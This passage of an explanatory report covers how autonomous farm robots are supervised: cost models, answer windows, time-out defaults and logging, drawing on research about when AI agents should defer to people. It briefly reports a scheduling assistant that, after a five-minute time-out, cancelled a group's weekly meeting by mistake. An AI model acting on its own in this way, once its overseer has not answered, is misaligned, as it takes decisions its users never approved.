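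But a smaller share is not always better. Maritan and colleagues modelled the trade-off between the cost of a person's time and the cost of an idle robot. The most profitable share ranged from 13% to 85%, depending on the interventions the robots needed, where the supervisor was, and how many robots there were. A range that wide is a reason to be cautious about any single figure, including the 10% that makes robots look attractive in the English model.

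An example shows why the best share changes so much. Suppose every stop needs a visit, the supervisor's time costs £20 an hour and the robot's idle time costs £30 an hour. A supervisor who waits in the field restarts the robot in six minutes. One who works at the farmhouse takes 30 minutes to arrive, five to fix the problem and 30 to return.

If the robot stops once every two working hours, staying at the farmhouse costs about £19.60 per hour of robot work, compared with £22.50 for staying in the field. If it stops once an hour, the farmhouse costs about £39 and the field £25. The two options cost the same at about one stop every 1.7 hours.

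Three robots working in the same field can share one supervisor, and keeping the supervisor there becomes cheaper once each robot stops more than about once every five hours. This ignores the chance that two robots stop together, which adds the queueing delay described earlier. Each robot now takes up about 33% of the supervisor's time instead of 100%, although the supervisor is just as attentive to the field as a whole.

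If a farmer could clear most of these stops from a phone, they would avoid those journeys and lose most of their reason to stay in the field. A law that allows remote answers can therefore save more labour than one that only allows the supervisor to leave the cab.

### Forty hours a week

Ørum and colleagues instead limited the time available, modelling a 200-hectare Dutch farm with 40 hours a week for supervising robots. They varied how many minutes of attention each robot needed per hour of work. The shares and robot-hours in the table follow from those inputs by simple arithmetic.

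| Attention per robot-hour | Supervision share | Robot-hours that 40 hours can cover | Change in the farm's labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 8% | 480 | −21% |
| 15 minutes | 25% | 160 | −7% |
| 30 minutes | 50% | 80 | +2% |

If each robot needs five minutes of supervision an hour, one person's working week could cover almost three robots running day and night, but at 15 minutes an hour it couldn't quite cover one.

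Raising supervision from 5 to 15 minutes per robot-hour reduces the farm's labour saving by 14 percentage points, but going from 15 to 30 reduces it by only nine more. This is probably because of the 40-hour limit. When each robot-hour takes more attention, the farm can supervise fewer of them and presumably does more of the work conventionally, so the robots have less effect on the total. Linear interpolation between the last two results puts the saving at zero at about 27 minutes, or 44% of each robot-hour.

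Quint Pottinger's 2026 planting season suggests that supervision can take a small share of the day, at least on a Kentucky grain farm. His plan called for three visits a day and a last check from home at night. Assuming 20 minutes each, these would take 80 minutes of an 18-hour day, or about 7%. That leaves out answering texts, driving to the field, filling in the corners and repairing faults, any of which could easily double the total.

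### What the models leave out

A supervision share counts the minutes a person spends on the machine but not the hours that person has to be reachable. Two ten-minute calls during a ten-hour night are a share of just over 3%, yet they may deprive the farmer of a night's sleep or require a paid rota. Some Finnish dairy farmers found night alarms stressful even when they were rare. If a farm budgets only for the 20 minutes, probably nobody will answer the calls.

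More seriously, the models weigh the supervisor's time against machine time and crop income without including the chance that less supervision leads to an injury. In the 66-hectare example, cutting the supervision share from 50% to 10% saves 88 hours, or £1,760 a year. If a serious accident cost £500,000, one extra accident every 284 years on such a farm would cancel out that saving.

If a robot works 220 hours a year, that is one extra accident every 62,500 hours, which is far too rare to show up in the sparse accident record. We therefore can't tell from the record whether a share of 10% is cheaper than 50% once the cost of injuries is included, even though it is clearly cheaper in the labour models.

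The farm keeps the £1,760, but much of the harm from an accident may fall on a picker in the next row or a walker on a footpath. Unless the farm pays for that harm through insurance premiums or liability, the most profitable supervision share will be lower than the one those people would choose.

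## How long should the window be, and what should happen when it closes?

Since the law sets no time limit for an answer, the farmer or the machine's maker has to choose one. The choice depends on how much the wait costs and what the machine will do if no one answers. The amounts of money below are assumptions.

### When an answer is worth the wait

Suppose a tractor stops in front of debris that might damage its plough. It can drive on, or it can ask. Let *c* be the cost of an idle hour, *W* the expected wait in hours, *p* the chance that the hazard is real, and *H* the harm from hitting it. Driving on costs *pH* on average. Asking costs *cW* for the wait, plus *pmH* for the real hazards that the reviewer wrongly approves, where *m* is the reviewer's miss rate. Asking is therefore worth the wait when

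*cW* < *p*(1 − *m*)*H*

If *c* is £100, *p* is 5%, *m* is 10% and *H* is £500, an answer prevents £22.50 of damage on average, enough to cover the cost of waiting up to 13.5 minutes.

This version of the rule leaves out the cost of interrupting the farmer. If the farmer would pay £10 not to be woken, the limit falls to 7.5 minutes. The rule also leaves out alternatives other than driving on. If the tractor could safely go round the debris and leave £2 worth of ground unworked, it should do that without asking, because the reviewer's misses alone would cost £2.50 per request.

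Computer scientists study this choice under the name "learning to defer", in which a program either uses its own answer or passes the question to an expert. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the general condition that asking is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the loss caused by asking. For a halted tractor, most of the loss caused by asking is idle time.

Asking a reviewer costs more when the reviewer is busy. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) modelled a system in which a language model can send doubtful answers to a queue for human experts. The best policy accounts for the delay that each question adds for later ones, so the system should send only the more doubtful answers when the queue is longer. Suppose a question about debris takes a reviewer two minutes and holds up four other tractors. Those tractors lose a total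 of eight minutes, worth £13.33. The remaining £9.17 of benefit covers a wait of only 5.5 minutes.

### What a longer window buys

The 13.5 minutes is a limit on the average wait when an answer is certain to come. The best window is shorter, because the person may be out of reach. Suppose a person is reachable 70% of the time and then takes three minutes on average to answer, with exponentially distributed times. The share of requests answered within *t* minutes is

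0.7 × (1 − e^(−*t*/3))

The table applies this to the debris, assuming the tractor drives on when the window closes. The net benefit is £22.50 for each answer that arrives in time, minus the cost of all the waiting.

| Window | Answered in time | Average wait | Net benefit per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 44% | 2.2 minutes | £6.24 |
| 6.3 minutes | 61% | 3.7 minutes | £7.60 |
| 10 minutes | 68% | 5.0 minutes | £6.81 |
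| 30 minutes | 70% | 11.1 minutes | −£2.75 |

A half-hour window is worse than never asking. It gets hardly any more answers than a ten-minute window, and the tractor stands idle for the full 30 minutes whenever nobody is there to answer. *Late but Valuable* (2026), which tests language models against deadlines, also values an answer by its gain over the fallback action and gives late answers no value.

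Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, worked out when a machine should stop waiting for a person. If the chance of an answer in the next minute stays constant and each minute costs the same, a machine that was right to ask should wait indefinitely. In the debris example, the chance falls over time because a long silence suggests that the farmer is out of reach. After ten minutes without an answer, the probability that the farmer is reachable has fallen from 70% to 8%. Another minute costs £1.67, so waiting is worthwhile only while the chance of an answer is above 7.4% a minute, which it is for the first 6.3 minutes.

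Adding a second person raises the response rate much more than extending the window beyond ten minutes. If an unanswered request goes to a second, equally reachable person after five minutes, 86% of requests get an answer within ten minutes and 91% within thirty, provided the two people's availability is independent. Alerting both at once would raise the ten-minute figure only to 89% and would disturb the second person every time instead of in 43% of cases.

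The second person also needs to know what the question is about. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn that escalation doesn't work if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to decide. *AutoSwarm* (2026), a system for coordinating software agents, keeps an expired question open and provides context by passing it to a superior with the original objective and the available evidence. For a tractor, that would mean sending the picture, the location and a note that the farmer has not replied.

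### Why harm to people needs a fixed limit

The same formula could cover people if *H* were large enough. Suppose an injury costs £2 million and there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that a shape in the tractor's path is a person. An answer is then worth £18, which justifies a wait of just under 11 minutes. If the wait would be longer, driving on is the better choice under the formula.

That result depends on a probability that nobody can measure that precisely. If the probability were 1 in 10,000, the limit would be 108 minutes. The result also depends on the machine, since a tractor that costs £200 an hour to leave idle would wait half as long for the same walker. The farmer benefits from a shorter wait, but the walker bears the risk. For these reasons, possible harm to people should be a fixed limit, not something weighed against the cost of delay. The machine should stay stopped as long as it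 can't rule out a person in its path, however long the answer takes.

Designers of software agents use similar limits. The escalation rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sends every irreversible action to a person, even when the agent is confident and the cost is within budget. Users of the research agent described in *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) can authorise whole classes of risk beforehand, but no setting lets the agent approve a high-risk confirmation itself.

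The argument against a strict rule is that no sensor can rule out a person with certainty, so a limit of zero risk would keep every machine parked. Farmers already drive tractors when they are tired. If, for example, a tired driver overlooks one person in 50 and the machine overlooks one in 500, a rule that puts the farmer back in the cab would make the field more dangerous.

This is a good argument for comparing the machine with a real driver instead of a perfect one. But nobody has published either error rate for farm work, and when a request goes unanswered at two in the morning, the alternative to letting the machine proceed is often to leave it parked, which is safer than having either the machine or a person drive. The comparison is most useful earlier, when makers and regulators decide how much sensor confidence to require before a machine may move. The same standard should apply when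 the farmer is asleep.

### What to do when nobody answers

Scerri and his co-authors used software assistants that rescheduled meetings for their research group and asked the user when they were unsure. At first, the assistants waited indefinitely for an answer, which left colleagues sitting in meeting rooms. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself, and one assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting by mistake.

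Users took an average of five minutes to answer at a workstation and an hour on a handheld device. If response times followed an exponential distribution, as Scerri and colleagues assumed in their model, 37% of workstation answers and 92% of handheld answers would have missed a five-minute limit. They conclude that a fixed limit works well when the software's decision is nearly as good as the user's, but badly when the user's is much better.

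The choice of default matters most when a decision has a hard deadline. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) describes a simulated conveyor on which each part must be diverted within 400 milliseconds or pass through. With perfect decisions, the cost was 0.03 per part at delays of up to 380 milliseconds. At delays of 400 milliseconds or more, every decision came too late, and the cost was 7.52 per part whether or not the decisions were perfect.

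Farm decisions include both kinds of delay, and in some of them doing nothing also causes harm.

| Decision | Cost of waiting | Suggested time-out default |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle that may be a person | Idle time | Stay stopped |
| Other obstacle with a clear way round | Idle time | Go round and record the spot |
| Spraying before the wind rises | Nothing until the last safe start, then the whole opportunity | Cancel, and offer a smaller job if time remains |
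| Irrigation in a heatwave | Crop damage that grows with the delay | Give a limited amount of water |

**Obstacles.** On tractors with Sabanto's kit, infrared sensors divide the ground ahead into three zones. According to Sabanto's *Error*, an object in either of the two nearer zones stops the tractor and pauses the job. The farmer has to draw a new plan with a hole around the object before running another job. Staying stopped is the safest default, but it costs £400 if four hours of the night remain. A £10 detour is clearly better if the sensors show that the whole route is free of obstacles.

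In Fierce Sensors' *CNH self-driving tractors to dodge deer, fallen trees with AI*, the machinery maker CNH gives the example of a sprayer that meets a fallen branch. Driving over a small branch may damage less of the crop than going round it, but driving over a large one would be unwise. The farmer could therefore choose a different default for each job, such as a detour in stubble and a halt in a standing crop.

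Some stops need no answer. Burro's *Autonomous Operation*, a guide to one of the company's self-driving farm vehicles, says that the machine should resume by itself once someone moves the object out of its path.

**Spraying.** In the earlier example, with calm air from six until nine and a two-hour job, the offer to spray expires at seven. If the farmer hasn't answered by then, the system should cancel the job, because nobody can recover spray that has drifted onto a neighbour's land. *Right to History* (2026), a design for controlling software agents, also treats a time-out as a refusal. At half past seven, the system could still offer to spray three-quarters of the field. It would be better to send the first request at two in the afternoon, which would give the farmer five hours to answer without leaving any machine idle.

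**Irrigation.** Suppose a missed night of watering in a heatwave costs £1,500 in lost yield, while unnecessary watering costs £60. Watering is then the better default if the chance that the crop needs it is above 3.8%. This calls for a veto window. But a burst pipe could flood the field, so the default should be limited, perhaps to half the planned amount, with an automatic shut-off if the flow is abnormal. Half the water also allows another day to reach the grower. Scerri and colleagues' assistants could similarly gain time by postponing a meeting, though one postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

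### How to need fewer answers

A farmer can avoid many time-outs by approving a job beforehand, as Quint Pottinger did each morning when he started a day's planting. For spraying, the farmer could attach conditions to the approval. For example, the sprayer may treat one field between six and nine this evening if the wind at the boom stays below four metres a second and nobody comes within 50 metres. If the farmer is reachable 70% of the time, a sprayer behind an approval gate would miss three calm evenings in ten because the farmer didn't respond, while one with conditional approval would miss none for that reason.

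The machine has to be able to measure every condition, and it should treat a condition as unmet if its sensor fails. The approval should cover only the job the farmer saw. The agent in *Research-Native by Construction* rejects an answer if the choices have changed since it asked the question. Under the same rule, approval for one herbicide would not carry over to a substitute. In *Right to History*, an approval triggers a new check of the agent's permissions, which may have changed during the wait. A sprayer should likewise recheck the wind before it starts.

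A machine that skips the spot and returns later avoids nearly all the loss from an hour's wait, as long as it has other ground to work. If the return trip takes six minutes, skipping saves time whenever the expected wait is longer than that. Skipping works best in tillage. A planter that leaves a row half finished may have trouble getting back to the same place, and a sprayer may crush more of the crop on a second visit.

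The tractor should still send its question at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models software agents that share one person who is only sometimes available. An agent with other work to do should often ask sooner than one with nothing else to do, because the person can answer while the work continues. The agent can also withdraw its question if it finds the answer first, as a tractor could if its next pass showed that a deer had gone. Across 864 simulated cases, the paper's method for coordinating these choices had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three common rules for when to ask.

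Their model also shows why a fixed ranking of requests can go wrong. In one example, two requests are waiting, and the person should answer the more urgent one first. If a third arrives that only a person can resolve, the person should instead start with the less urgent of the original two. The agent with the urgent request will probably find the answer by itself, which leaves the person free for the third. On a farm, the urgent request might come from a tractor halted by dust that is likely to clear.

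Batching suits minor questions that don't stop the machine, such as whether to leave a wider margin around a tree on the next pass. If eight arrive in a day and each interrupts the farmer for three minutes, they take 24 minutes in total. Answering them in two ten-minute sessions would save only four minutes, but a single ten-minute session would save 14, worth £4.67 at £20 an hour.

If batching makes each question wait four hours on average, it saves money as long as an unanswered question costs less than about 15p an hour. A halted tractor costs £100 an hour, so a question that has halted one never belongs in the batch.

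Machines can also learn which requests are worth making. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to ask when it was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to be able to help. Twenty people each supervised a real four-legged robot exploring outdoors for three ten-minute sessions, while checking the objects it had detected. The robot used the learned policy in one session, asked under fixed rules in another (for example, when it had moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds), and never asked in the third.

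| Average per session | No requests | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Requests that led to useful help | None | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 52 | 44 | 39 |

The learned policy made 37% fewer requests than the fixed rules, and the robot explored 14% more ground. This is encouraging for farms, where a farmer can't free a tractor stuck in mud by phone. But the participants were at the controls throughout, and the researchers' separate simulation assumed that people answer instantly, so neither test shows how the policy would perform when the farmer is asleep.

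A machine with the option to ask won't necessarily use it well. In *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), a test of AI models that plan robot tasks, the option reduced the average cost, including penalties for failure, of electrical tasks by 13.5% to 27.5%. In tasks involving people, it cut the cost from 10,100 to 5,800 for GPT-4o mini but raised it slightly for the larger GPT-4o.

### What to log

An operator can replace the assumed figures in these calculations with records from the farm.

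| What to log | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|
| When each request left the machine, reached the phone, and got an answer | The expected wait, *W* |
| Requests that nobody answered, with the time of day and who was on call | Availability |
| What each object turned out to be | The chance of a real hazard, *p* |
| Reviewers' answers to test pictures of known hazards | The miss rate, *m* |
| Idle time, unworked ground and damage after each time-out | The cost of an idle hour, *c*, the harm, *H*, and the cost of the default |

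The log should include answers that arrive after the window closes. If the system deletes a request after ten minutes, the operator can't tell whether the farmer would have answered in eleven minutes or not at all, so they can't judge whether a longer window would help.

Human review should also cover some stops that the machine would normally clear on its own. Saketos and colleagues point out that a system gets feedback on its answer only when it sends the question to an expert. If it becomes overconfident about one kind of case, it stops sending those cases and its mistakes go undetected. Sending a random one in 20 of these stops to a reviewer would reveal some of the mistakes.

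A few hundred records are enough for a first estimate. With about 320 requests, the operator can estimate a 70% answer rate to within five percentage points. Hazards are rarer, so *p* is less certain. If 20 of 400 stops were for real hazards, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3.1% to 7.6%, so the 13.5-minute limit for debris could be between 8 and 21 minutes.

Day and night need separate estimates. If the log shows that the farmer is reachable 95% of the time by day and takes three minutes on average to answer, the best window for debris is nearly 13 minutes. If the farmer is reachable 54% of the time at night and takes ten minutes on average, the chance of an answer is only 5.4% a minute even at the start, below the 7.4% that would justify waiting. The tractor should then skip the debris at once and leave the question for the morning.
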